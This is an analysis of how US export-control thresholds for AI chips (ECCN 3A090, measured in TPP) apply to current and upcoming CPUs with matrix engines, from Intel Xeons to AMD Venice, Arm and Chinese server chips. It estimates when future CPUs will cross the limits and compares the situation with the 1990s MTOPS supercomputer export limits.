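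The advertised all-core turbo may not apply when the matrix engines are busy, even though it looks like a sensible compromise. Heavy matrix work draws a lot of power, and a CPU slows down to stay within its limits. KitGuru reported Intel's 2026 clock tables for the Xeon 698X, an 86-core workstation CPU. Its all-core turbo falls from 3.0 GHz with ordinary instructions to 2.0 GHz with AMX, and its base clock falls from 2.0 GHz to 1.1 GHz, although a single core can still reach 4.2 GHz with AMX.

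| Clock speed used for the Xeon 698X | TPP |
|---|---|
| 1.1 GHz (AMX base) | 1,550 |
| 2.0 GHz (AMX all-core turbo, or ordinary base) | 2,818 |
| 3.0 GHz (ordinary all-core turbo) | 4,227 |
| 4.2 GHz (AMX maximum turbo) | 5,918 |

The lowest of these scores is below every limit in 3A090, and the highest is above 4,800, the level at which paragraph a covers even workstation chips. The owner of a 698X can also overclock it, or run it faster than its advertised speeds.

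Clock slowdowns vary a lot with the chip and the instructions. In 68 benchmarks on the 8592+, Phoronix's *Intel 5th Gen Xeon "Emerald Rapids" AVX-512 Performance* recorded a typical peak of 2.95 GHz with 512-bit vector instructions and 3.01 GHz without them. But those tests compared vector instructions, and AMX can do eight times as much 8-bit arithmetic per cycle.

If AMX lowered the all-core turbo of the two server Xeons by a third, as it does for the 698X, the 8592+ would score 2,027 and fall outside 3A090, and the 6980P would score 4,474 and move from paragraph a to paragraph b. The server chips differ from the 698X in design and power limits, so their real slowdown could be larger or smaller.

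The all-core turbo for AMX seems to fit the definition best, because TPP depends on how many MACs the chip can perform per second, and this is the highest speed at which all the matrix engines can run together. Where a manufacturer doesn't publish it, the ordinary all-core turbo gives a cautious overestimate. BIS has set no standard for CPUs, so exporters could reasonably arrive at different answers. The current wording also gives CPU makers a reason not to advertise operations per second, since BIS would treat the highest advertised figure as the chip's speed.

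Intel's classifications suggest that it does not treat these CPUs as controlled AI chips. It lists both the 6980P and the 8592+ under ECCN 5A992.c, which covers mass-market encryption products. If Intel believed that the chips also reached the 3A090 limits, it would presumably use the ".z" paragraph of 5A992 instead. Calculating the score at the base clock would explain the choice for the 8592+, but not easily for the 6980P, which scores 4,194 even at its base clock. Intel may be using a lower clock for AMX, or it may think that 3A090 doesn't cover CPUs at all.

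These listings are Intel's own classifications, not formal rulings. Intel calls them "strictly a recommendation" and tells users to check the regulations themselves. Its separate page of export metrics, which Intel last reviewed in September 2026, describes two older measures of processor performance and does not mention TPP.

### How many CPUs did CSET find over the limits?

CSET analysed more than 900 AI chip products, including CPUs with hardware for AI, and focused its checks on those with a TPP of 1,600 or more. Where a manufacturer reported operations per second, CSET multiplied that figure by the bit length. Most CPU makers did not report operations per second, so CSET calculated this figure by multiplying operations per core per cycle by the number of cores and the clock speed. It used the all-core turbo speed where it could find one and the base clock otherwise, and it ignored overclocking.

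The analysis found 13 Intel Xeons that appeared eligible for License Exception NAC, which puts them in paragraph b. Tesla's D1 chip and three versions of Tachyum's Prodigy CPU might need a full licence for China.

The count of 13 depends on which clock speed is used. The 8592+ would drop out at its base clock, so two similar CPUs could get different results because the manufacturer advertised an all-core turbo for only one of them. If AMX slows fifth-generation Xeons as much as it slows the 698X, most or all of the 13 might drop out, since few Xeons of that generation could score much higher than the 8592+. CSET also could not find the die area of some chips, which left their density unknown.

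The data is also old. CSET cites Intel's 2023 revenue, says most of the CPUs reached volume production only in 2024, and discusses the foundry rules that BIS replaced in January 2025. It almost certainly left out the Xeon 6900P series. The 6980P, 6979P and 6972P all score above 4,800 by CSET's method, but CSET put no Xeon in the group that might need a full licence. Adding these three would give that group its first widely sold general-purpose CPUs.

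The four chips already in the group are weaker examples. For the Prodigy CPUs, CSET relied on performance figures from Tachyum, and it's unclear whether Tachyum has ever shipped them to customers. If it hasn't, they can't show that exporters already face the problem. Tesla has built the D1, but designed it to train neural networks in its own supercomputer. CSET counts it as a CPU because of its design, though its purpose is much closer to an AI accelerator's.

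### CPUs without a matrix engine

AMD is Intel's main rival in server CPUs, and ServeTheHome notes that its CPU cores have no equivalent of AMX. AMD's EPYC server CPUs rely on 512-bit vector units. With two of these performing 128 8-bit MACs per cycle, a core scores:

TPP per GHz = 2 × 128 × 8 ÷ 1,000 = 2.048

This is one-eighth of the figure for AMX. The EPYC 9965 has 192 cores, 50% more than the 6980P. Even at a generous 4 GHz on every core, its TPP would be 1,573, and it would need about 6.1 GHz to reach 2,400. It could pass 1,600 at about 4.1 GHz, but 3A090 would then cover it only if its logic dies totalled no more than 500 square millimetres, which is very little for a CPU of this size.

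Some of Intel's own server CPUs also lack AMX, because Intel puts the matrix engine only in its larger, faster P-cores. Its E-cores are smaller and use less power, so more of them fit in a package. The Xeon 6990E+ has 288 E-cores and an all-core turbo of 2.8 GHz, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Xeon 6 Clearwater Forest puts 18A in the data center*. Its vector instructions are only 256 bits wide. If each core can start two of them per cycle, the chip's TPP is about 826, roughly an eighth of the 6980P's, even though it has more than twice as many cores.

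The gap in TPP is much wider than the gap in AI performance. At equal clock speeds, the 6980P has 5.3 times the TPP of the EPYC 9965. But when Intel ran four small language models, using 16-bit numbers, on servers with two 6980Ps and servers with two EPYC 9965s, it measured its own chips at only 1.2 to 1.38 times the speed of AMD's. Intel chose the tests and had an incentive to pick ones that favored AMX.

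This is partly because TPP leaves out the time a processor spends waiting for data from memory. For its peak figures, CSET assumes that all the data is already in the core's registers, that each operation can start without waiting for another, and that the chip has enough cooling. Real programs rarely meet all of these conditions, so TPP is a poor guide to how useful a particular CPU is for AI.

### Arm chips with SME

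Because each chip designer decides how fast to make SME, Arm's matrix extension, it has no single score per core. A unit with 512-bit rows can serve as an example. Each row holds sixteen 32-bit numbers, so one instruction performs 16 × 16 = 256 MACs. If the unit starts one such instruction per cycle, its score is:

TPP per GHz = 2 × 256 × 32 ÷ 1,000 = 16.384

This equals the score of an Intel core with AMX, but chips differ in how many of these units they contain. Apple has used SME since its M4 processor, and its chips appear to share one matrix unit among a group of cores. At 4 GHz, a unit like the one above would have a TPP of about 66, and a chip would need 25 of them to reach 1,600. Apple's laptop and phone processors have only a few groups of cores, so their CPUs are far below the limits. Apple does not advertise a peak speed for its matrix units, so the TPP figure is an estimate based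 on the instructions.

SME has so far appeared mainly in phones and personal computers, which 3A090 doesn't cover below a TPP of 4,800. Arm server CPUs have generally relied on vector units instead. CSET's data included one Arm server product, Nvidia's Grace CPU Superchip, but CSET did not name it among the products over the limits. But a server CPU with one 512-bit SME unit in every core would score as high as a Xeon with the same core count and clock speed.

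### Chips that combine a CPU with other processors

Many chips contain a GPU and a neural processing unit (a small AI accelerator) alongside the CPU cores, and all of them count towards the chip's TPP. A laptop chip whose CPU scores 130, its GPU 500 and its neural unit 300 has a TPP of 930, even if no program ever uses all three at once.

This could matter more for data-centre chips. If a CPU with a TPP of 2,000 shares a chip with a GPU that has a TPP of 3,000, the total is 5,000 and the chip comes under paragraph a. If the two were separate products, each with a density of 2.0, the CPU would be outside 3A090 and the GPU would come under paragraph b.

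It's also unclear whether all the units have to use the same number length, because the definition doesn't address this directly. For example, a chip might have a GPU that scores 900 with 16-bit numbers and 600 with 8-bit numbers, and a neural unit that scores 400 and 800. Adding the best score of each gives 1,700, while using one length throughout gives at most 1,400, which is below every limit. The right answer is probably 1,700, since the highest TPP normally counts.

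A similar question is whether to count both the vector units and the matrix engine in each Xeon core. CSET appears to count only the faster of the two. Counting both would raise each core's score from 16.384 to 18.432 per GHz. At their base clocks, the 8592+ would score 2,241, still outside 3A090, and the 6980P would score 4,719. Raising the 6980P's base clock from 2.0 to 2.04 GHz would then be enough to put it in paragraph a.

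## When will coming CPU generations cross the limits?

Intel's next large server CPU, due in the second half of 2027, should pass a TPP of 4,800 at almost any clock speed Intel might choose. AMD's newest server CPUs have as many cores but no matrix engine, and even the largest has a TPP below 2,400. AMD plans to add a matrix engine in its next generation, probably around 2028. Smaller servers will take longer to reach the limits, and laptops and phones are far below them.

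### Growth since 2023

The table splits the TPP of Intel's largest AMX models into its factors. It uses the ordinary all-core turbo speed because Intel publishes separate AMX clock speeds for only a few of these models.

| Launch | Top model | Cores | 8-bit MACs per core per cycle | All-core turbo | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Xeon Platinum 8490H | 60 | 1,024 | 2.9 GHz | 2,851 |
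| December 2023 | Xeon Platinum 8592+ | 64 | 1,024 | 2.9 GHz | 3,041 |
| September 2024 | Xeon 6980P | 128 | 1,024 | 3.2 GHz | 6,711 |
| Total growth | | 2.13 times | None | 1.10 times | 2.35 times |
| Growth per year to December 2026 | | 21% | None | 2.5% | 24% |

Core counts drove most of the rise. With 60 cores, the 6980P would have scored 3,146, only 10 per cent more than the 8490H.

Almost all the growth came in one step, when Intel doubled the core count in 2024. Its P-core range still tops out at 128 cores, according to eWeek's *Intel’s 256-Core Diamond Rapids Xeon Targets AMD’s Venice in 2027* (2026). Launch dates are therefore a better guide than the yearly average to when the next rise will come.

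Intel has added number formats to AMX since 2023, but apparently no extra multipliers, and a new format alone doesn't necessarily raise TPP.

### Break-even clock speeds

For a chip with a known core count and matrix engine, the TPP formula gives the clock speed at which it reaches each limit.

| Chip | TPP per GHz | Reaches 1,600 at | Reaches 2,400 at | Reaches 4,800 at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 192 cores with AMX | 3,146 | 0.51 GHz | 0.76 GHz | 1.53 GHz |
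| 256 cores with AMX | 4,194 | 0.38 GHz | 0.57 GHz | 1.14 GHz |
| 256 cores with twice AMX's throughput | 8,389 | 0.19 GHz | 0.29 GHz | 0.57 GHz |
| 256 cores with 512-bit vectors only | 524 | 3.05 GHz | 4.58 GHz | 9.16 GHz |
| 288 Intel E-cores with 256-bit vectors | 295 | 5.43 GHz | 8.14 GHz | 16.28 GHz |

A 256-core chip that relies on vectors scores 1,573 at 3 GHz and passes 1,600 at a slightly higher clock speed. At that score, ECCN 3A090 would cover it only if its logic dies fit into 500 square millimetres, which is less than 2 square millimetres per core, including cache and input and output circuits. In practice, a vector-only CPU of this size is outside the limits until it reaches 2,400.

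### Intel's Diamond Rapids and its successors

| Product | Maximum cores | Matrix support | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Diamond Rapids | 256 | AMX | Due in the second half of 2027 |
| Intel Coral Rapids | Not announced | Not announced | Due in mid-2028, according to a leak |
| AMD Venice | 256 | Vectors only | On sale, with more models due in 2027 |
| AMD's Zen 7 server CPUs | Not announced | ACE | Probably around 2028 |
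| Nvidia Vera | 88 | Vectors only | In production |
| Fujitsu MONAKA | 144 | Vectors only | Due in 2027 |
| LX2 (China) | 304 | SME in every core | In use in a supercomputer |
| Huawei Kunpeng 920 72F8 | Not published | SME in every core | Available |

Diamond Rapids is Intel's next Xeon with P-cores. Sistla, Intel's chief architect for Xeon performance, lists up to 256 cores and an AMX that supports 8-bit floating-point numbers in the presentation *Diamond Rapids*. Intel (2026) calls this version of AMX "enhanced", but neither document gives its operations per cycle or the chip's clock speed. If each core performs as many operations per cycle as today's cores, the 256-core model will score 8,389 at 2.0 GHz and 13,422 at 3.2 GHz.

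Only an unusually low clock speed would keep the 256-core chip below 4,800. Intel guarantees an AMX speed of 1.1 GHz for its Xeon 698X workstation chip, and 256 cores at that speed would score 4,614. Paragraph b would still cover the chip unless its logic dies totalled more than 2,884 square millimetres. The total could be large, because Intel stacks the core dies on base dies that hold the shared cache, and both layers may count. But the die area matters only if BIS accepts the guaranteed clock speed.

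Intel seems to have added the 256-core version recently to match AMD, according to ServeTheHome's *Intel Diamond Rapids the 2027 Intel Xeon at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). This makes little difference under the export rules, because even a 192-core version would exceed the 4,800 limit at 1.53 GHz.

The launch date of Diamond Rapids looks fairly firm. ServeTheHome expects the launch in the second half of 2027. *Intel Diamond Rapids shows signs of life in SC26 demo* (Roach, 2026) reports that the chip appeared at two exhibitors' booths at a supercomputing conference in November, and that one booth had a running server.

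Plans beyond that are less certain. According to a leak described in Tom's Hardware's *Intel's upcoming Xeon 7 'Diamond Rapids' server CPUs reportedly delayed to 2027*, a 512-core version will follow a few months after the first models. With today's AMX, it would pass the 4,800 limit at 0.57 GHz. The leak also put the next family, Coral Rapids, in mid-2028, starting with models that have eight memory channels. Intel cancelled the eight-channel version of Diamond Rapids, so buyers of mid-range servers may have to wait until 2028 for a new generation.

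### AMD's Venice and the new x86 matrix instructions

AMD put Venice, its sixth generation of EPYC server CPUs, on sale in November 2026, as Le Monde Informatique's *AMD EPYC Venice* (2026) reported. The largest model, the EPYC 9996, has 256 cores, a base clock of 2.55 GHz and a maximum of 4.1 GHz. If its vector units do as much per cycle as those in AMD's previous generation, its score is:

Base clock: 2.048 × 256 × 2.55 = 1,337

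Maximum clock: 2.048 × 256 × 4.1 = 2,150

The second figure is still below 2,400, even though it is too high if, as is probable, only a few cores can run at the maximum speed at a time. Other Venice models have fewer cores. According to TechRadar's *AMD's Venice is the first 2nm x86 server chip*, AMD will not ship the full range until 2027. AMD also plans to release a related 72-core chip called Verano, for servers that host AI accelerators, in the second half of 2027. At its top speed of 5 GHz, Verano would score only 737.

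AMD's position could change with AI Compute Extensions (ACE), matrix instructions that AMD and Intel designed together for the x86 architecture both companies use. AMD (2026) describes ACE as future support in its white paper on Venice. HWCooling's *x86 ACE Instructions* connects ACE with Zen 7, the core design that follows Venice's. AMD launched its last three server generations in November 2022, October 2024 and November 2026, so a Zen 7 server CPU would arrive in late 2028 if AMD keeps that pace.

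An ACE instruction takes two 512-bit rows of numbers. With 8-bit data, each row holds sixteen groups of four numbers. The processor pairs every group in one row with every group in the other, multiplies the four matching numbers and adds up the products:

16 × 16 × 4 = 1,024 MACs

A 512-bit vector instruction performs 64 MACs, which explains the 16-fold gain reported in TweakTown's *AMD and Intel Unveil ACE*. A core that starts one ACE instruction per cycle would have the same TPP as an Intel core with AMX and eight times the TPP of today's AMD cores.

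However, the ACE specification lets AMD choose the number of multipliers, as xpu.pub's *Matrix Multiplication Comes to x86* (2026) explains. A small core could compute the result one row at a time with its existing vector multipliers, and its TPP might then not rise at all.

The table shows what a 256-core CPU running at 2.5 GHz would score with different versions of ACE.

| 8-bit MACs per core per cycle | TPP | Position |
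|---|---|---|
| 128 (same as today's vectors) | 1,311 | Outside |
| 256 | 2,621 | Paragraph b if density is at least 1.6 |
| 512 | 5,243 | Paragraph a |
| 1,024 (full rate) | 10,486 | Paragraph a |

AMD would therefore reach paragraph a with only half the matrix throughput of an Intel core.

The article on xpu.pub predicts modest versions of ACE, which would add about 3 per cent to the CPU's area, compared with 12 per cent for AMX. The main reason it gives is that ACE has no instruction for storing a finished block of results directly in memory, so a program has to move the results out row by row, and a large array of multipliers would spend much of its time waiting.

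This argument is convincing for small matrices but weaker for the large ones in language models. A layer with 4,096 inputs needs 1,024 ACE instructions to complete one block of results, after which the program moves out only 16 rows. AMD could have good reason to build a fast version if it wants to compete with Intel on AI work.

Matrix engines could also become larger. Ludloff (2026), in *x86 AMX/ACE with &gt;8 tiles*, described how engines with 16 or 32 tiles would work; AMX has 8. Extra tiles don't raise TPP by themselves, but they make it easier for software to keep more multipliers busy.

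### Arm server CPUs

Nvidia's Vera, the CPU that accompanies its newest data-centre GPUs, has 88 cores, each with six 128-bit vector units. Arm's vector instructions for small matrices perform 32 MACs on 128 bits of data, according to *Ozaki Scheme II Is Fast on CPUs Too* (2026). If all six units can run these instructions at once, each core performs 192 MACs per cycle and the chip's TPP is 270 per GHz. Even at 4 GHz, its TPP would be 1,081, and it would need to run at 5.9 GHz to reach 1,600.

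Fujitsu's MONAKA also lacks a matrix engine, but it has more cores. If each of its 144 cores performs 128 MACs per cycle, as AMD's do, it will score 1,180 at 4 GHz. Fujitsu has described a successor called MONAKA-X, which has a matrix engine and is intended for a Japanese supercomputer due around 2030.

No Western server CPU appears to have SME2 yet. *Ozaki Scheme II Is Fast on CPUs Too* lists Apple's M4 family and Arm's C1 cores as the designs that had it in 2026. A server chip with a full-speed 512-bit SME2 unit in every core would have the same break-even points as one with AMX.

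### Chinese server CPUs

A Chinese organization has already built such a chip, the LX2. It is an Arm CPU for LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen that has no GPUs. The chip has 304 cores running at 1.6 GHz, each with its own SME unit, according to *High-Order Spectral Element Methods for Wave Propagation on ARM Multicore CPU* (2026). *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) gives a peak of 1,920 trillion 8-bit operations per second for a two-chip node, or 960 trillion for each chip.

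TPP = 960 × 8 = 7,680

The LX2's highest score is 60 per cent above the limit of 4,800 and close to the 7,969 that 304 Intel cores with AMX would score at 1.6 GHz. It is calculated from a published number of operations per second, so most of the dispute over which clock speed to use does not apply. The LX2 scores only 3,859 with 16-bit numbers, but the limit applies to a chip's highest score.

The LX2 is an unusual CPU, built for scientific computing and AI, with high-bandwidth memory and a power budget of 690 watts. It shows that a CPU can pass the limit by a wide margin, but it is weak evidence of when CPUs in ordinary business servers will.

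Huawei's Kunpeng 920 72F8 is closer to an ordinary server chip. *SMEPilot* (Chen and Chen, 2026) lists it with one SME unit per core. Huawei hasn't published the speed of these units. If they were as fast as AMX per clock cycle, 64 cores would reach a TPP of 2,400 at 2.29 GHz. Huawei has also announced the Kunpeng 950, with up to 192 cores, for late 2026. With equally fast units, 192 cores would pass 4,800 at 1.53 GHz.

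### Estimated crossing dates

The dates below assume that core counts double every three years, as in Intel's top AMX model, which had 128 cores in 2024 and will have 256 in 2027. A typical mid-range server CPU had 64 cores in 2025 and an entry model had 16, so both counts double in 2028, 2031 and so on. The dates also assume that matrix engines run at 2.0 GHz, the all-core AMX speed of the Xeon 698X, and that CPUs without a matrix engine run at 3.0 GHz.

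| Scenario | Server class | Reaches 2,400 | Reaches 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput per core stays flat | Top | 2024 | 2027 |
| Throughput per core stays flat | Mid-range | 2028 | 2031 |
| Throughput per core stays flat | Entry | 2034 | 2037 |
| Throughput doubles in the next generation | Top | 2024 | 2027 |
| Throughput doubles in the next generation | Mid-range | 2028 | 2028 |
| Throughput doubles in the next generation | Entry | 2031 | 2034 |
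| New CPUs have no matrix engine | Top | 2030 | 2033 |
| New CPUs have no matrix engine | Mid-range | 2034 | 2037 |
| New CPUs have no matrix engine | Entry | 2040s | 2040s |

For Intel, flat throughput is the best guess, since the 8-bit speed of an AMX core appears not to have changed in three generations. AMD's CPUs follow the last scenario until Zen 7. After that, when they cross the limits depends on how many multipliers AMD builds for ACE.

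The choice of clock speed has a large effect. At 3.0 GHz, close to the ordinary all-core turbo of many Xeons, a CPU with AMX scores 50 per cent more. In the flat scenario, every crossing of 4,800 then comes three years earlier. Today's 64-core models would score 3,146, and their successors would come under paragraph a in 2028.

The dates for entry models are probably too early. Many small businesses need only a few cores, so manufacturers have less reason to double core counts every three years.

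Die area could shift the dates in either direction. A top model with 512 cores and no matrix engine would score 3,146 in 2030, but it would come under paragraph b only if its logic dies totalled 1,966 square millimetres or less, and they could easily total more.

Smaller chips could come under the rules sooner because newer processes fit the same cores into less space. A 64-core CPU with AMX scores 2,097 at 2.0 GHz, and the 8592+ needs 1,526 square millimetres for that many cores. If a later process reduced this area to 655 square millimetres, the chip would come under paragraph b without reaching 2,400. At 354 square millimetres, it would come under paragraph a. In the flat scenario, entry models have 64 cores in 2031, so some could need a licence three years before the date in the table.

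### What could change these dates

Power limits reduce how much extra cores add to TPP, because each core has to run more slowly. Tom's Hardware lists the same 600-watt limit for AMD's 192-core EPYC 9966 and 256-core EPYC 9996. The larger chip has a third more cores, but its base clock is 2.55 GHz instead of 2.9 GHz, so its TPP at base clock is only 17 per cent higher.

This could reduce Diamond Rapids' score but probably not keep it under 4,800. If Intel had to halve the 6980P's clock speed to double its cores, the new chip would run at 1.6 GHz and still have a TPP of 6,711. The LX2 runs at 1.6 GHz with more cores than that and matrix engines of similar speed.

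Intel could also sell more server CPUs without AMX, such as its E-core Xeons. The Xeon 6970E+, launched in the second quarter of 2026, has 192 E-cores and an all-core turbo of 3.0 GHz, which gives it a TPP of about 590. Buyers who mainly run web servers have little use for AMX, so these models could take a larger share of sales even while the top P-core models go far beyond the limits.

Several cores could also share one matrix engine. Apple's M4 Pro has one SME unit for every five performance cores, and MediaTek's Dimensity 9500 phone chip has one for all eight cores, according to Chen and Chen. Sharing is a better design, according to the article on xpu.pub, because few programs need the matrix units on many cores at the same time.

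A 256-core server CPU with one AMX-speed matrix unit for every eight cores would have 32 matrix units and score 524 per GHz, the same as a chip with only vector units. This assumes that exporters count only one type of unit. If they had to count both, the score would double to 1,049 per GHz and reach 2,400 at 2.29 GHz.

Chen and Chen's measurements give some support for counting both the SME units and the ordinary cores. Two SME units reached 2.92 trillion 16-bit operations per second, eight ordinary cores reached 1.85 trillion, and all of them together reached 4.27 trillion, about 90 per cent of the two separate figures combined. The SME units and cores can clearly work at the same time, although BIS might still count only the faster kind.

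Finally, manufacturers could leave matrix work to separate accelerators. Intel presents Diamond Rapids as the processor that coordinates AI systems, and its new Crescent Island GPU as the chip that runs the models. If customers buy both, Intel could save chip area by making AMX smaller. There is little sign of this so far, since Intel is keeping AMX in Diamond Rapids and AMD is adding ACE. A change of plan would take years to reach customers, so it is more likely to affect CPUs launched after 2028.

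### Laptops, phones and workstations

Laptop and phone chips are much further from the limit, because only the 4,800 TPP limit applies to them. *LOw-cOst yet High-Performant Sparse Matrix-Matrix Multiplication on Arm SME Architectures* (2025) lists a peak of 33.3 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the CPU in Apple's M4 Pro, a laptop and desktop chip. This is a TPP of about 266, one-eighteenth of the limit. If the chip's TPP doubled every three years from 2024, it would reach 4,800 in about 2037.

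The M4 Pro's GPU adds about 256 and its neural processing unit about 304, for a total of roughly 826. Future laptop chips may therefore reach the limit sooner than their CPUs would alone, but mainly because of their GPUs and neural processing units.

ACE would make little difference to this. A 24-core laptop CPU with a full-speed version of ACE would score 1,966 at 5 GHz. It would need 59 cores to reach 4,800 at that speed. Phone chips have fewer cores and less power, and they often have only one SME unit.

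Workstation CPUs could reach the limit much sooner because they are closely related to server models. A 128-core successor to the 86-core Xeon 698X would come under paragraph a at 2.29 GHz, even if Intel sold it only for desktop use.

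## How did ordinary processors overtake the supercomputer export limits of the 1990s?

In January 1996, the US government set a limit of 2,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) on the computers that companies could sell to military buyers in China and Russia without a licence. By October 1999, some desktop computers with a single processor exceeded that speed. The government kept raising its limits to stay ahead of such products, and by January 2002 the limit for the same countries had reached 190,000 MTOPS.

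### Why the controls used a speed limit

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies used a committee called CoCom to agree which goods to keep from the Soviet bloc. In 1984, the United States and Japan, the main makers of supercomputers, added their own arrangement for these machines, according to *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the General Accounting Office, the investigative arm of Congress. They worried that fast computers would help other countries design nuclear weapons, break codes or detect submarines.

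Officials could seldom tell what a buyer would do with a computer. Staff at the US nuclear weapons laboratories told GAO that a buyer could easily hide what a machine was running, and that a thorough check would be costly and require experts.

A speed limit avoided this problem, as the limits on AI chips do today. It also made sense while supercomputers were rare and only a few companies built them, because a limit could cover nearly all of these machines without affecting office computers.

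### How CTP worked

The Commerce Department began using MTOPS in 1991, as the unit of a measure called Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP). The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994) sets out the official method, which has three steps. (The bureau took its present name, BIS, in 2002.)

1. Find how many operations each computing element, such as an adder or a multiplier, can perform per second. Integer operations count for a third as much as floating-point ones.
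2. Multiply by a factor for the length of the numbers, which is 1/3 + length ÷ 96. This is 1 for 64-bit numbers and 2/3 for 32-bit numbers.
3. Add up the elements. The fastest counts in full, and every other element that shares its memory counts at 75 per cent.

Intel's Pentium III, a desktop processor of 1999, can serve as an example. Its published scores fit this formula if each chip has one element that adds two 32-bit numbers per clock cycle and another that multiplies two. At 733 MHz, or 733 million cycles per second:

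Each element: 2 × 733 × 2/3 = 977 MTOPS

One processor: 977 + 0.75 × 977 = 1,710 MTOPS

Two processors: 977 + 0.75 × 3 × 977 = 3,176 MTOPS

CTP gave more credit for operations on short numbers than TPP does. If a processor could do twice as many operations on 32-bit numbers as on 64-bit ones, its CTP was a third higher for the 32-bit operations, while its TPP would be the same for both. This helped cheap microprocessors score well. When BIS replaced CTP with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) in 2006, it said in the Federal Register notice *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* that CTP did not adequately distinguish commodity systems from specialised vector supercomputers.

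CTP also had a gap for networked computers. Exporters did not add together the scores of computers connected by an ordinary local network, so a room full of PCs had no combined score.

### The limits from 1993 to 2002

In September 1993, companies could export a computer without a licence only if it was no faster than a PC with a 33 MHz Intel 486 processor, according to Tech Insider's *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers*. An amateur could buy such a PC for about $1,000.

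In February 1994, the Bureau of Export Administration raised the threshold for a "supercomputer" from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS, after agreeing the change with its partner in the supercomputer arrangement. US negotiators had wanted 2,000. Slower computers had separate limits, and exporters still needed a licence to send anything above 260 MTOPS to the most tightly controlled destinations.

President Clinton announced a larger reform in October 1995. In the White House's *Statement by the President* (1995), he argued that controls should focus on products with significant national security uses that were not already too widely available to control. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) then divided the world into four tiers:

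- Tier 1 included western Europe, Japan and Canada, and had no speed limit.
- Tier 2 included South Korea, Southeast Asia and most of Latin America.
- Tier 3 included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and the Middle East.
- Tier 4 consisted of countries such as Iran and North Korea, which could buy almost nothing.

The table gives the speed, in MTOPS, above which an exporter needed a licence.

| Announced or in force | Tier 2 | Tier 3, civilian buyers | Tier 3, military buyers |
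|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 20,000 | 12,300 | 6,500 (from January 2000) |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | None | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | None | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The government usually chose these limits by predicting which computers would soon be on sale. In 1996, it expected computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to become widely available within two years. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1999), officials said they had based the 12,300 limit on an eight-processor Intel computer due in mid-2000. In February 2000, the White House called 12,500 a "realistic and enforceable" level (White House, 2000). Six months later, it chose 28,000 because it expected eight-processor computers of 26,000 MTOPS in early 2001, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000).

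The outgoing Clinton administration announced its last increase in the limit in January 2001, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) merged Tier 2 into Tier 1. A year later the Bush administration raised the Tier 3 limit to 190,000. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports seven revisions since 1993 and a nearly thousandfold increase, which matches the rise from 195 to 190,000.

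Faster processors account for only part of the rise in the limit. The 1999 limit of 12,300 MTOPS allowed for eight processors at about 1,540 MTOPS each, while the 2002 limit of 190,000 MTOPS allowed for 32 at about 5,940 each. Speed per processor increased by a factor of 3.9, but the number of processors also quadrupled, so the government was also changing its view of an ordinary computer, from one with eight processors to one with 32.

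### When desktops and small servers reached the limits

In 1998, GAO rated a 350 MHz Pentium II at 408 MTOPS. Its predecessor, the Pentium Pro, would have scored about 233 MTOPS at 200 MHz if it did as much work per cycle. That was far below the 1996 limits, but this desktop processor of late 1995 would have exceeded the 195 MTOPS threshold that defined a supercomputer until February 1994.

The other figures in the table are manufacturers' estimates that GAO collected in October 1999. Willamette was Intel's code name for the chip it later sold as the Pentium 4.

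| Processor | One | Two | Four | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentium Pro, 200 MHz | 233 | – | – | – |
| Pentium II, 350 MHz | 408 | – | – | – |
| Pentium III Xeon, 550 MHz | 1,283 | 2,383 | 4,584 | 8,983 |
| Pentium III, 733 MHz | 1,710 | 3,177 | – | – |
| AMD Athlon, 700 MHz | 2,130 | – | – | – |
| Motorola PowerPC G4, 400 MHz | 2,469 | – | – | – |
| Pentium III Xeon, 750 MHz (due July 2000) | 1,750 | 3,250 | 6,250 | 12,251 |
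| Willamette, 1,000 MHz (due late 2000) | 2,667 | 5,000 | – | – |

Workstations with two processors reached 2,000 MTOPS first. Under the CTP formula, two Pentium IIIs passed that level at about 462 MHz, and Intel launched the chip in early 1999 at 450 and 500 MHz. Jones, a reporter for a computer trade publication, wrote that year that exporting a two-processor workstation to China would in theory require government approval. Single-processor desktops with the Athlon or the G4 reached that level by October. Servers with eight Pentium III Xeons also exceeded the 7,000 MTOPS limit for civilian buyers in 1999.

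In July 1999, President Clinton's chief of staff, John Podesta, predicted at a briefing that a laptop costing a few thousand dollars would exceed 2,000 MTOPS by that autumn, according to a transcript published by the Bureau of Export Administration.

Apple used the export limit to advertise the Power Mac G4, which it launched at the end of August 1999 and promoted as a supercomputer. One television advertisement showed the computer surrounded by tanks while a narrator said that the US government had classified it as a weapon and that Pentium PCs were harmless.

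The G4 exceeded 2,000 MTOPS, largely because its vector unit handled four 32-bit numbers at a time, but the advertisement exaggerated the consequences. Apple could sell the computer without a licence in Tiers 1 and 2, and to civilian buyers in Tier 3 if it notified the Commerce Department and no agency objected. Only military and weapons-related buyers in Tier 3, and buyers in Tier 4, faced stricter rules. A Pentium PC with two 733 MHz processors also scored higher than the 400 MHz G4.

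In April 2000, newspapers reported that the Japanese trade ministry had placed export controls on Sony's PlayStation 2, a games console that had gone on sale the month before. The ministry classified it as a general-purpose product with possible uses in conventional weapons, and the newspapers mentioned a fear that its graphics hardware could help guide missiles. Sony advertised a peak of 6.2 billion floating-point operations per second. If these were all 32-bit operations, the console's CTP would be between 3,100 and 4,100 MTOPS, well above the old US limit of 2,000.

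### Why Goodman and his colleagues expected low limits to fail

Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart made the main argument for higher limits in *Building on the Basics* (1995), a Stanford University study for the Commerce and Defense departments. They argued that a government cannot enforce a limit on computers that are too common and portable to track, and that trying to do so burdens its own companies, fails to stop determined buyers and damages the credibility of its other export controls.

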